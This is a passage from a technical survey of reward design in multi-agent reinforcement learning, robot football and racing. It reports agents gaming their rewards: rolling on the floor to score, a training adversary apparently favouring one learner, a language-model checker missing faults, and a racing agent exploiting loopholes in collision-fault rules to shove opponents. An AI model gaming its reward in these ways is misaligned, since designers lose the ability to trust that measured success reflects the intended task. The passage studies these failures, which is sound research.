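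*Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is more critical of these results and describes the solo scoring as unreliable. It reports cooperative solutions in a similar task, both when players learned separately and when one learner controlled them jointly, so this kind of football doesn't itself rule out teamwork.

### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

One way to assign credit is to compare the team's result with what it would have been had one player done something else. A *difference reward* gives player i

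Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where G is the team's reward, a is everyone's actions, a₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except i, and cᵢ is a default action such as standing still. If B stands still, the two terms are equal and B receives 0, even if A scores. If B makes its run, it receives 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04.

For a single decision, player i's action doesn't affect the subtracted term, so any change in that action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. In a long match, a player's earlier moves can affect later subtracted terms, so the player might gain reward by steering into situations where standing still would be disastrous.

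Difference rewards also require knowing what would have happened under the default action. Sunehag and colleagues note that these rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state. A simulator can replay a situation with one player held still, though this takes extra computation for every player, but a real match can't be replayed.

A *counterfactual baseline* replaces the replay with an estimate. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a training method from 2017, uses a central network that learns to predict the team's future reward Q from the full state s and everyone's actions. It then rates player i's action by

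Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

The sum runs over every action b the player could have taken, weighted by the probability its policy πᵢ gives that action. If A passes half the time and shoots half the time, its average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Passing therefore scores 0.1 and shooting scores −0.1. A distant player whose choices make no difference scores 0 whatever A does.

Both methods remove much of the noise that teammates add to a player's reward, but they don't prevent every case of idleness. When B, the beginner, takes a shot that A would have taken better, accurate credit for that shot is still about −0.35, so B learns to leave the shooting to A. Having each player practise alone first, as DeepMind's humanoid footballers did in their drills, avoids this because the player has no competent partner to hinder.

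### Whether a pair is better than its parts

Two agents that are each strong individually can earn a good team score without teamwork. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) test for this by swapping partners in a grid game where two predators chase two prey. They measure how much a trained pair improves on two random predators, then subtract the improvement each member brings when paired with a random partner.

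For example, suppose two random predators make 1 capture per 100 steps, a trained pair makes 5, and the pair's members make 4 and 2 when each is teamed with a random partner. The pair's gain over the random predators is 4, and the members' separate gains are 3 and 1. Subtracting these from the pair's gain leaves 0, so the two hunt independently. A member that added nothing with a random partner might be an idle teammate, or it might be a specialist that needs its usual partner.

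Atif and colleagues compared predators that learned separately, each from its own reward, with predators that learned centrally, using one table of values for their joint actions and the team's summed reward. The centrally trained predators coordinated no more than the others. Choosing the best joint action cut capture time by 42% in one setting on a 5×5 grid, in which the prey were faster and no agent tired. It didn't help on an 8×8 grid, where in most cases the predators had never tried the best joint action. A single predator could catch prey alone in this game, so central learning might help more in a task that needs two.

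### Players that drift

The full eleven-a-side matches in R2D-RL, the two-dimensional football environment from June 2026, show how little a player far from the ball can learn from a team reward. All eleven learners received 1 when their team scored and −1 when it conceded, plus the bonus for moving the ball into better positions. MAPPO did best, losing by an average of 10.6 goals. QMIX lost by 19.0, and ParaDQN, which chose low-level commands such as turn and dash, lost by 25.9.

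In example matches, Qin and colleagues saw players far from the ball moving in fixed directions, and goalkeepers showing no clear goalkeeping behaviour in the penalty area. ParaDQN's players often stayed almost in place, turning on the spot. Qin and colleagues did not test what caused these behaviours.

The available actions may explain why the symptoms differed. In the version with high-level actions, the action mask left a player away from the ball with little except short moves up, down, left and right, and it couldn't stand still. A player with no reason to prefer one place to another would therefore drift. ParaDQN's players could turn, so in the same situation they would spin instead.

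This differs somewhat from the problem that Sunehag and colleagues described, because no teammate was competent enough for another player's exploration to spoil its play. The training may have been too short. Thirty million steps amount to about 10,000 matches, in which each player had to distinguish its own small contribution from those of ten teammates.

### Rewarding influence on a teammate

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, pay an agent for making a teammate's useful follow-up more likely. Their method first picks out the action that should change the team's situation most, judged by where agents and objects are and who holds what. It then predicts whether each teammate will take that action within the next four steps. With n agents, agent i receives

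rᵢ = 1/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(qⱼ − wⱼ, 0)

where wⱼ is the predicted chance that teammate j follows up, given only the current situation, and qⱼ is the chance once i's action is known as well. Suppose a pass raises one teammate's chance from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers another's from 0.10 to 0.05. The passer receives (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075, before the designer scales the bonus.

They developed the influence bonus in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game on a grid, and compared it with a bonus for handing items over. In a kitchen where three agents have to pass ingredients along, ordinary training averaged 105 points over 12 runs, the influence bonus averaged 156, and the handoff bonus averaged 48. Some teams trained with the handoff bonus kept exchanging items without making progress on the meal. The influence bonus was less useful where agents could manage alone. A self-play baseline did better in three of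 the six three-agent kitchens.

Sheng and Paleja also ran a preliminary test in Google Research Football, with three attackers against three defenders and a goalkeeper. Both teams trained with MAPPO for 30 million steps and then played 10 episodes.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With influence bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in 10 episodes | 1 | 7 |
| Passes as a share of actions in possession | 6.3% | 9.0% |
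| Steps holding the ball without passing | 564 | 322 |

Ball-holding fell by 42.9%, but that figure is hard to interpret. Episodes in this simulator's practice scenarios often end when a team scores. If these episodes did too, a team that scored more had less time to hold the ball. The share of passes avoids this problem, and it rose less. Ten episodes are also too few to judge a training method whose results in the cooking game varied widely from run to run.

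Both football simulators model the body only crudely. R2D-RL's players move on a flat plane, and those in Google Research Football pass, shoot or sprint by selecting a single action. These results are evidence about how players learn to cooperate when they don't also have to keep a jointed body upright.

### An adversary that helps one learner

Designers can also create a team by accident, by giving a common reward to agents that they meant to keep apart. Dharna and colleagues recount a case involving PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020 to generate training tasks automatically. It trains three agents. An adversary designs tasks, and two learners, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The adversary's reward is

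antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist is also trained to widen this gap, and the protagonist is trained to narrow it. The aim is to find tasks that the antagonist has shown to be possible but the protagonist still has to learn. An impossible task gives the adversary no reward, since both learners fail.

Dennis and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot learning to move, with an adversary that could change a joint's resistance during an episode. Training failed. The adversary appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and to make things easier for the antagonist, which would widen the score gap it was rewarded for. Suppose the antagonist would score 80 and the protagonist 70 under equal conditions, a gap of 10. If the adversary stiffens the joint only for the protagonist and its score falls to 20, the gap grows to 60, although neither learner has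 become better or worse at moving.

Dennis and colleagues did not establish how the adversary told the two learners apart. It may have recognised them from the robot's state once they had begun to move differently. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise, but nobody showed that it did. If it didn't, "collusion" is too strong a word, because the adversary could have produced the whole effect alone. Dharna and colleagues are cautious in their account, but their closing comment treats the adversary's recognition of its partner as fact.

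Replaying the forces from one learner's episode on the other would have helped show how much of the gap came from unequal treatment. A possible remedy is to make the adversary choose its disturbances before the episode and apply the same ones to both learners, so that it can't adjust them to the learner it faces.

### Rewards written by language models

Balancing individual and team incentives by hand is laborious, and *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models for much of the work. A language model, GPT-4o, splits a task for two robots into stages and writes a reward function for each, with instructions to reward the team as a whole. After the robots train on a stage, o4-mini, a model that can read images, uses snapshots and recorded positions to judge whether they succeeded. If they failed, it suggests changes and GPT-4o rewrites the reward, up to three times per stage. If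 every attempt fails, the system keeps the best policy and moves on to the next stage.

In one task, two robot arms had to lift a pot by its handles and keep it level. With an early reward that included one term for height and another for balance, the arms never lifted the pot the required 5 centimetres. The revised reward raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, halved the weight on balance and no longer squared the height. A pot on a table is already level, so the arms may have received reward under the old version for leaving it there.

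The table shows success rates for lifting the pot and for two tasks with four-legged robots, one where both robots go through a narrow gate and another where one steadies a seesaw while its partner climbs. In Eureka, an earlier method, a language model also rewrites rewards, but the robots train directly on the final task.

| Source of the reward | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the simulator | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% |
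| Eureka | 83.3% | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| CRAFT | 78.3% | 59.3% | 94.7% |

One policy trained with the simulator's own reward sent only one robot through the gate. CRAFT's staged training clearly helped on the other two tasks, but the reported averages cover only the best three of five attempts with each method. On the seesaw, CRAFT's other two attempts never succeeded, so its average over all five is about 36%.

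The image-reading model is the main check during training. Choi and colleagues compared its verdicts with the simulator's own test of success in 35 trials of the final tasks. It correctly rejected all 23 failures but also rejected five of the 12 successes. Wrongly rejecting a success only leads to extra training, so this is the safer kind of error. But with only 23 failures, a checker that passes about one failure in ten could still have rejected them all. The comparison also leaves out the intermediate stages, which differ from one attempt to the next and have no fixed test.

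Choi and colleagues found that the checker relied more on the recorded numbers than on the pictures, so it could miss faults that a person would see at once. The simulator's test can also miss faults, because it counts the pot as lifted whenever the pot is more than 10 centimetres up and tilted by no more than 30 degrees, however the arms got it there. Some of Eureka's policies twisted the arms around the pot and raised it through incidental contact, without a stable grip. These lifts passed the test but would be difficult to reproduce on real arms.

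People still supplied the task descriptions, an example reward and the functions a reward could use. They also told the advising model not to propose penalties, including for collisions or for undoing progress. Choi and colleagues tried only the gate task on hardware, using two models of robot dog and a motion-capture system that supplied their positions. The robots succeeded in 13 of 20 runs without further training.

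## Football on real robots

A football policy trained in simulation can exploit a fault in the physics engine if this helps it win. The same behaviour may make a physical robot fall over or break. Researchers have run learned football policies on small humanoids and four-legged robots, and some RoboCup teams use learned movements in refereed matches, so there is now some evidence about which behaviours still work outside a simulator.

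In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues taught a small humanoid robot, the Robotis OP3, to play one-a-side football. *Science Robotics* published the final version in 2024. The robot is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorised joints. It plays on a pitch of 5 by 4 metres, with ramps around the edge that roll the ball back into play. Fourteen cameras track the robots and the ball, so the policy receives their positions directly instead of working them out from images. The policy sets a target angle for every joint 40 times a second. The researchers did all the training in the MuJoCo simulator, then ran the finished policy unchanged on the robots.

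### Two skills, then self-play

The researchers first trained two policies. One learned to get up from the floor by matching poses taken from the robot's existing get-up routine. The other learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost immediately and stayed down. The scoring policy never had to get up, because its training episodes ended whenever it fell.

A third policy then learned the full game, at first by imitating the other two. When it was upright it imitated the scoring policy, and when it was on the ground it imitated the get-up policy. In each case it maximised

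(1 − λ) × expected future reward − λ × D(π ‖ skill)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own choice of actions and the skill's. The weight λ rises towards 1 while the expected reward is below a set threshold and falls to 0 once the reward exceeds it. The player therefore stops imitating when it no longer needs to, and can go on to improve on both skills.

The player trained against saved copies of itself. Haarnoja and colleagues used only copies from the first quarter of training so far, plus an untrained player, so that the opponents improved slowly. Using all the saved copies made training unstable and produced weaker players. The researchers also trained some players directly against the six opponents used for testing. These players did slightly worse in the tests than the self-play players, which had not trained against those six.

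### What each reward term prevents

The get-up policy had one reward term, with a weight of 1, for matching the target pose. The other two policies had the following terms, which all applied at every step except those for goals.

| Term | Scoring skill | Full game | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | Playing without trying to win |
| Conceding a goal | 0 | −1,000 | Leaving the goal undefended |
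| Speed towards the ball, per metre a second | 0.05 | 0.05 | A beginner never reaching the ball |
| Forward speed, per metre a second | 0.1 | 0.1 | A beginner never learning to walk |
| Moving towards an opponent less than 1 metre away | Up to −1 | Up to −1 | Running into the opponent |
| Being on the ground, off the pitch or in the goal area | Ends the episode | −0.5 | Lying down, leaving the pitch or camping in the goal |
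| Keeping the torso upright | Up to 0.015 | Up to 0.02 | A forward lean that topples the real robot |
| Torque at the knees | −0.01 × torque | −0.01 × torque | Impacts that break the knee gears |

In the full game, a player also receives no positive reward while it is on the ground, so it earns nothing for a goal if it is lying down when the ball goes in.

A player could collect the forward-speed bonus by walking in circles. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so circling forever at 0.57 metres a second earns a discounted reward of about 5.7. At that speed the robot can walk the length of the pitch in just under nine seconds, and a goal nine seconds away is worth about 27. Circling is worth more only if the goal is more than about 13 seconds away. The weights suit a small pitch, but on a larger one the same bonus might make circling worth more than scoring. The bonus was needed because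 the scoring policy didn't learn at all without it.

The bonus for speed towards the ball mattered less. Without it, the scoring policy learned more slowly but ended up slightly better, while the full player ended up slightly worse.

The penalty for approaching an opponent equals the cosine of the angle between the player's direction of movement and the direction to the opponent. A player running straight at a nearby opponent is therefore penalised 1 point a step, or 40 points a second. Taken literally, the formula would also reward the player for moving away, because the cosine is then negative. Since the formula ignores speed, a player could dash towards its opponent, back away slowly and gain more reward than it lost. Haarnoja and colleagues do not report this behaviour, so their code may set negative values to zero.

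### Rolling on the floor and standing still

The two separate skills turned out to be necessary. Without them, players settled on one of two bad solutions, depending on the reward.

Players rewarded only for goals scored and conceded never learned to get up. Instead, they rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. A goal earned the same reward whether the player was standing or on the floor, and a robot that couldn't yet walk reached the ball sooner by rolling. Standing up would have brought no reward until the robot could also walk and kick. The simulated humanoid teams that trained without drill priors got stuck in a similar way.

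Players that received the full set of rewards learned to get up but then stood still, and never learned to walk despite the two speed bonuses. The reward weights may explain this. Suppose that a beginner can walk towards the ball at 0.1 metres a second and needs two seconds to get up after a fall. Walking forever would earn it a discounted total only 1.5 higher than standing still, while a single fall would lower the total by about 28. Standing still is therefore better if trying to walk raises the chance of an immediate fall by more than about 5%, and a beginner's chance of falling is surely higher than that. The reward for scoring goals would outweigh the loss from falling, but a robot that doesn't walk never scores, so it never receives that reward.

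With separate training, a fall lost the robot little reward while it was learning to walk. A fall ended the episode in the scoring drill, so the learner lost only its future rewards, which total about 1.5 for a robot that can only stand. By the time a fall meant losing 28 in reward, the player was imitating a policy that could already walk.

### How well the robots played

The OP3 comes with scripted routines for walking, turning, kicking and getting up. Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the walking and turning routines on a real robot and compared them with the learned policy, using ten trials for each.

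| | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (metres a second) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Turning speed (radians a second) | 0.71 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| Time to get up (seconds) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Ball speed after a standing kick (metres a second) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |

The scripted walk keeps the robot's weight over its feet and the soles almost flat. With the learned walk, the robot leans forward, lands on its heels and pushes off from the edges of its feet. It turns by spinning on one corner of a foot, a movement that Haarnoja and colleagues say would be hard to script. But the learned policy fell in three of 13 turning trials, while the scripted routine stayed upright in all ten of its trials. The researchers left out the three falls when they calculated the learned policy's speed.

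The scripted walk is fairly easy to beat. Other researchers had reached 0.45 metres a second in simulation by optimising the kind of walking controller that top RoboCup teams used, although their simulated OP3 had unrealistically strong motors. The learned policy outperformed the scripted kick only when it could take a run-up, which raised the ball's speed to 2.77 metres a second. The scripted kick couldn't use a run-up because it doesn't account for the ball's position.

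In a staged test, the robot started face down and had ten seconds to get up and score past a motionless opponent. The real robot got up and kicked the ball in all 50 attempts and scored in 29 (58%). The simulated robot scored in 35 of 50 (70%). With 50 attempts each, a gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

In another test, run in simulation, the opponent stood motionless with the ball. In all ten trials, the player first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot, and then turned to challenge for the ball. When the opponent stood away from the ball, the player went straight to the ball. The reward had no term for blocking, and some RoboCup teams program this movement by hand. The penalty for approaching an opponent may have contributed, because the direct route to the ball was also the route to the opponent. But a detour on either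 side would have avoided that penalty, and the player always chose the side that protected its goal.

On the real pitch, the researchers placed a motionless opponent between the player and the ball. The player walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. These tests show that the player takes an opponent's position into account, but not how well it plays against a skilled opponent that moves.

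### What randomisation and hardware filter out

Players learned two physics exploits in simulation that caused problems on the real robots. They leaned far forward as they walked, which made them faster in MuJoCo but often made the real robots fall. They also stamped and kicked hard enough to break the real robots' knee gears, which could not break in simulation.

The researchers discovered the damage when they ran early policies on the hardware, and then added the reward terms for posture and knee torque. Afterwards the robots rarely broke their knee gears. The posture term gives the full reward for any tilt below about 11.5 degrees, so the finished policy still leans slightly.

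Other safeguards worked during training. In each episode, the simulator varied the following:

- floor friction, from 0.5 to 1.0
- errors in the joint angles, up to 2.9 degrees either way
- the position and tilt of the motion sensor
- an extra weight of up to 0.5 kilograms on the torso, a seventh of the robot's own weight
- delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds in what the policy observed

It also shoved the robot every one to three seconds. Without the variation and shoves in training, policies fell within a step or two on the real robots and couldn't score.

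Domain randomisation discourages an exploit by making it unreliable. Suppose a trick gains a player 10 points when friction is above 0.9 and loses it 5 points otherwise. If all values between 0.5 and 1.0 are equally likely, the trick gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points on average, and training removes it. If failure loses only 1 point, the average is +1.2 and the trick stays. Randomisation therefore works best against exploits that lose many points when they fail. The shoves make failure worse for any trick that needs precise balance, since a robot that is barely balanced will fall at the next shove.

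A filter on the motor commands makes another kind of exploit difficult, such as vibrating against the ball to collect a touch bonus. Each command is four-fifths of the previous command plus one-fifth of the policy's current output. If the policy switches a joint between two extremes at every step, the filter shrinks the movement to a ninth of its size.

These measures don't catch faults that are the same in every episode. The simulated motors always delivered exactly the force the controller requested, but real motors weaken as the battery drains. The policy was so sensitive to this that the robots could play for only five to ten minutes per charge. The measures also miss gradual damage, because a ten-second test doesn't reveal it. The hip joints worked loose and the angle sensors drifted, so the robots needed regular repairs.

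Testing on real hardware closes the physics gap only for the behaviours tested, and it doesn't close the reward gap or the rules gap. The foot-corner pivot works on a real robot, so it is a skill rather than an exploit, even though it looks odd. A rebound off the boundary ramps would also work on a real robot, and only a referee could rule it out.

Haarnoja and colleagues also made a first attempt at replacing the tracking cameras with the robot's own. They trained a player in a realistic visual model of their laboratory. It scored all ten of its penalties in simulation and six out of ten on the real pitch, where it hit the post three times. A later project by Tirumala and colleagues extended this approach to full one-a-side matches. In early experiments with two-a-side football, a player learned to stay away from the ball when its teammate was closer, but it also moved less nimbly.

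### Teams of four-legged robots

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained Unitree Go1 robot dogs to play with one or two attackers against a single defender. Each robot carries a laser scanner and a computer, calculates its own position and broadcasts it to the others. The robots use no outside cameras or central controller, so they can play outdoors.

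The policy has two levels. The lower level consists of three separately trained skills (walking, dribbling and kicking) that set the joint angles 50 times a second. The upper level picks a skill and one of eight directions, or stops the robot, five times a second. The two-level policy won 98.3% of 1,000 simulated games against a motionless opponent. A single policy that controlled the joints directly won 37.5% and often sent the ball off the pitch.

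Su and colleagues also trained a skill for stopping an incoming pass. In every run, the upper policy used it early on but then stopped using it, because turning to face the ball and turning back took too long. Dribbling or kicking the ball while it was still rolling was faster, so the researchers removed the skill.

Attackers and defenders learned in turn:

1. The attackers trained against a pool of defenders, which at first contained one that moved at random and one that always walked towards the ball.
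2. After each round of testing, the researchers computed a score equal to the share of games won plus half the share drawn.
3. Once the score reached a threshold (0.8 in the one-a-side game), a copy of the attackers' policy joined the attackers' pool and its training stopped.
4. The defenders then trained against that pool until they reached their own threshold, and the attackers took over again.

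By the third round of the one-on-one game, the attacker had learned to bounce the ball off a wall and into the goal. The defender learned to move early to where the rebound would arrive. The researchers filmed real robots doing both.

With two attackers, the tactics took longer to develop. In an early round, the defender broke up a pass and scored from the counterattack. By the 15th round, one attacker would wait on the ball until the defender came close, then pass to its partner, which had already moved ahead. By the 24th, one attacker stood in the defender's way while its partner took the ball past. The first attacker then received a pass and shot. According to Su and colleagues, the defender could hardly reach the ball once the attackers had learned this. They show the obstruction only in simulation. The real robots did pass and score, but against a defender that always walked towards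 the ball, and the paper gives no success rate for those games.

### Why obstruction paid

Su and colleagues write that they gave no explicit reward for coordination. That is true, but the reward came closer to asking for obstruction than this suggests. These are the terms for the upper policy:

| Event or condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Scoring | 1,000 |
| Conceding | −1,000 |
| Ball leaves the pitch | −500 |
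| Ball further forward | 1 |
| Ball moving forward | 1 |
| Approaching the ball, for the closest teammate only | 0.3 |
| Too close to another robot | −3 |
| Too close to the boundary | −0.3, and no positive rewards |
| Falling over | −5 |
| Opponent close to the ball | −5 |

An attacker that keeps the defender away from the ball avoids the last penalty. If both penalties apply in full at each decision, the attacker gains 2 points by standing too close to the defender, as long as this keeps the defender off the ball. It may not need to stand that close. The tactic is still emergent, since no reward term specifies how to keep the opponent away. But the pressure to score was not the only reason for it.

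A safety rule may have made obstruction easier still. Before a robot walks anywhere, a hand-written check predicts where the robots will be and stops that robot from walking into another. The check applies to both teams, in training and on the real pitch. It stops an attacker from barging into the defender, but it also keeps the defender from pushing past an attacker in its way. A blocker is therefore more effective in this game than in one that allows some contact. Training one pair of teams with the check and another with only a collision penalty would show how much the check matters.

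The penalty for losing the ball over the line could also encourage a defender to kick it out deliberately, if the defender is the learner and the penalty applies to it. Kicking the ball out ends the game, with no throw-in for the attackers, and carries a penalty of 500, compared with 1,000 for conceding. The defender should therefore clear the ball off the pitch whenever its chance of conceding is above one half.

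### What a referee would allow

The table compares the relevant fouls in *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), published by football's lawmaking body, IFAB, with the rules for robots in RoboCup's *SPL Rules 2025* (2025). The RoboCup rules governed a league for small humanoids that has since merged into a new one.

| Tactic | Laws of football | RoboCup's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing the ball off a wall beyond the line | Impossible, since the ball is already out of play | Also out of play |
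| Moving early to meet a rebound or block a shot | Legal | Legal |
| Waiting on the ball to draw the defender in | Legal | Legal, with limits on covering the ball |
| Stepping into a defender's path away from the ball | Free kick | Not pushing unless forceful contact destabilises the defender |
| Standing still in a defender's path | Legal | Never counts as pushing |
| Rolling to the ball and knocking it in | Depends on whether it endangers anyone | Illegal |

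Su and colleagues describe their robot dog attacker as actively blocking the defender's path while its partner has the ball, so a referee applying the laws of football would probably stop play. A player may stand between an opponent and the ball if the ball is within playing distance and the player doesn't hold the opponent off. If the ball is further away, moving into the opponent's path is a foul, punished with an indirect free kick, or a direct one if there is contact. Standing in the way is not an offence, because every player has a right to its position. A policy trained under this rule might learn to get into position early and stand still, which is legal and nearly as effective.

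Writing the foul into a reward function would be difficult, because the penalty would have to depend on whether the blocker moved into the path or was already there, and on how far away the ball was. The penalty that Su and colleagues used depends only on the distance between robots, so it penalizes legal and illegal blocks equally, and it also penalizes ordinary challenges for the ball.

Several of RoboCup's rules seem meant to close loopholes that only a robot would use. A robot that falls must start getting up within five seconds or leave the pitch for 45 seconds. A field player may not stand with its legs spread wide for more than ten seconds, which would otherwise be an easy way to block shots. Touching the ball with an arm during a fall isn't punished, because clumsy robots do it by accident, but a goal scored that way doesn't count unless it is an own goal. This removes any reason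 to fall on the ball deliberately near the opponents' goal.

### RoboCup in 2026

Robots in football competitions now learn much of their movement, but people still write most of their tactics by hand. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes the software of a team from Bremen that won all eight of its matches in RoboCup's middle division in 2026, scoring 73 goals and conceding 3. The team's robots walk, kick and get up using policies trained by reinforcement learning, and a trained neural network finds the ball and the other robots in the camera image. People wrote nearly everything else, including the formations and the rules for passing.

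The robots choose a formation by majority vote. Each robot then works out who should take which position. The program first minimizes the longest walk any robot faces, then the second longest, and so on. For ten field players there are about 3.6 million possible assignments. Checking them all took around 150 milliseconds, too slow for software that updates 60 times a second, so the team switched to a method that takes less than one millisecond.

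Normally only the robot that can get behind the ball soonest goes for it. The robot already playing the ball gets a small advantage in this comparison, so that two robots don't keep swapping roles. The robot chasing the ball keeps its place in the formation, and no teammate moves across to fill the gap, which keeps the players spread out.

To decide whether to pass, the robot with the ball estimates the chance that a pass would reach each teammate and the chance of a goal from there, then multiplies the two. It passes if the highest product exceeds its own chance of scoring directly. A learned player has to discover this comparison from goals, as DeepMind's simulated teams partly did.

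Hand-written tactics also make it simple to obey a new rule. After a free kick, the kicker may not touch the ball again before another player does. B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) describes how, for a few seconds, the software adds a large time penalty to the kicker when comparing how quickly each robot can reach the ball, so another robot goes instead. A learned team would need the rule in its simulator, a large enough penalty for breaking it, and more training. Even then, it might still break the rule when a goal was worth the risk.

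The same software handles teams of one to eleven, but uses a separate set of formations for the largest. *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports a demonstration match between B-Human and HTWK Robots from Leipzig, the first between two full teams of eleven humanoids. In the work described here, the largest team of real robots with learned behaviour has two players.

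Both sides in that match used robots from the Chinese company Booster Robotics, so better hardware probably doesn't explain B-Human's 8–1 and 6–0 wins over HTWK Robots in the competition itself. *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (刘 and 魏, 2026) reports that 38 teams at the event used Booster's robots, including Tsinghua University's team, which won the final of the large humanoid division 6–2. In *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title as embodied AI in sports draws* (Jiang, 2026), the company says that teams used to spend much of their effort building robots and can now work on perception, decisions and teamwork. Using the same robot also makes it easier to see which team's software is better.

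Hasselbring and colleagues credit their results to the combination of older team-play software and new learned skills. The robots' fast walk, at up to 2 metres a second, let them contest the ball everywhere, and the tactics would have been much less useful without it. The match results can't show how much each part contributed, and nobody has tested B-Human's tactics against learned ones on the same robots.

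Newer research is extending learning from single movements to whole sets of skills. *SkillX* ran its policy on a real Noetix E1 humanoid. During training, each skill has its own network for estimating future reward, so dribbling and shooting can be judged by different standards. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* also moved its combined policy to a real humanoid. Both policies carry out commands, so they could replace the bottom layer of a system like B-Human's without changing its formations or passing rules.

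Dividing the work in this way also limits where specification gaming can arise. Reinforcement learning may still find a flaw in the reward for walking or kicking, but the result will be a strange walk or kick, which engineers can spot on a single robot. It can't learn to gain an advantage by blocking defenders, or discover good tactics, because it doesn't choose the tactics. Opponents can exploit flaws in the hand-written rules, but no training process plays millions of games in search of them. B-Human's robots averaged 0.4 penalties a game at RoboCup, the fewest of any team. The studies of learned tactics don't report fouls, so they have no comparable figure.

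## Racing and penalties for collisions

DeepMind's first simulated footballers could not foul each other because they passed through one another, and in matches between real robots the penalties for contact mostly protected the robots. Neither approach suits car racing. Drivers pass within inches of each other at the limit of their tyres' grip and expect opponents to race fairly, but the rules leave much of the judgement about fairness to human judges. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes an attempt to write fair play into a reward. It introduced Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that races in the PlayStation 4 game Gran Turismo Sport.

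### GT Sophy's eight reward terms

GT Sophy adjusts its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum of the terms below. Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks.

| Term | How the designers calculated it |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while the car is off the track |
| Leaving the track | Penalty: time off the track × speed squared |
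| Hitting a wall | Penalty: time in contact × speed squared |
| Tyre slip | Penalty for tyres sliding in a different direction from where they point |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost relative to each car up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | Penalty: difference in velocity, squared, when the agent hits a car in front |
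| Unsporting collision | Fixed penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault |

The last term applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest track, where there was no tyre-slip penalty and the penalty for leaving the track grew with speed instead of speed squared.

Several reward terms close loopholes. A car that cuts a corner gets no reward for the distance it covers off the track, and it also receives a penalty. Removing that penalty made the agent slower on one track, where its lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds and the share of laps within the limits fell from 98% to 90%. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) explains that a later agent also needed a wall penalty because it could otherwise use walls to change direction quickly, a tactic that would wreck a real car.

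With the progress reward alone, GT Sophy had little incentive to win, and it learned to follow a fast opponent and collect progress without risking a crash. The passing bonus rewarded it for overtaking. An agent that goes from 40 metres behind a car to 20 metres ahead gains 60 metres of bonus, and it loses the same amount if the other car regains its 40-metre lead. Two cars therefore can't accumulate bonus by repeatedly swapping places, for much the same reason that an agent can't accumulate potential-based shaping reward by repeatedly returning to the same state.

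### Assigning blame

In organised races, human judges called stewards review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. They tolerate a little accidental contact, and they consider how a collision affected the cars afterwards. The game's collision signal to GT Sophy indicated only that two cars had touched.

If a human driver brakes for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, GT Sophy may be unable to avoid hitting the car from behind. The stewards will probably penalise GT Sophy, even though the early braking set off the accident. The moment of contact alone does not distinguish this collision from a deliberate shove, so a reward that assigned blame correctly would have to depend on what both drivers could reasonably have expected.

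Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the developers first penalised every contact. The agent became too cautious and braked when other cars came past. With very large penalties, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove alone.

They then tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to recognise fault, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. Just over a week before the first public event, the agent was still pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively in tests against expert players, and the feedback was that stewards would disqualify it.

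### Ramming and yielding

A made-up example shows how both failures arise. Suppose that gaining or keeping a place is worth 10 points.

- A clean attempt to pass succeeds 60% of the time and causes accidental contact 10% of the time.
- Ramming the car ahead succeeds 90% of the time and always causes contact.
- When another car attacks, holding the line keeps the place 50% of the time, but the attacker hits the car 25% of the time.

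Backing off earns 0 in either situation. The table gives the expected reward for each choice, assuming the fault rule assigns fault to the agent for accidents during its own passes.

| Penalty | Clean pass | Ramming | Ramming that the fault rule misses | Holding the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for any contact | 5.8 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 5 for any contact | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 30 for any contact | 3 | −21 | −21 | −2.5 |
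| 15 for contact at fault | 4.5 | −6 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 for any contact, plus 10 if at fault | 4.5 | −6 | 4 | 3.75 |

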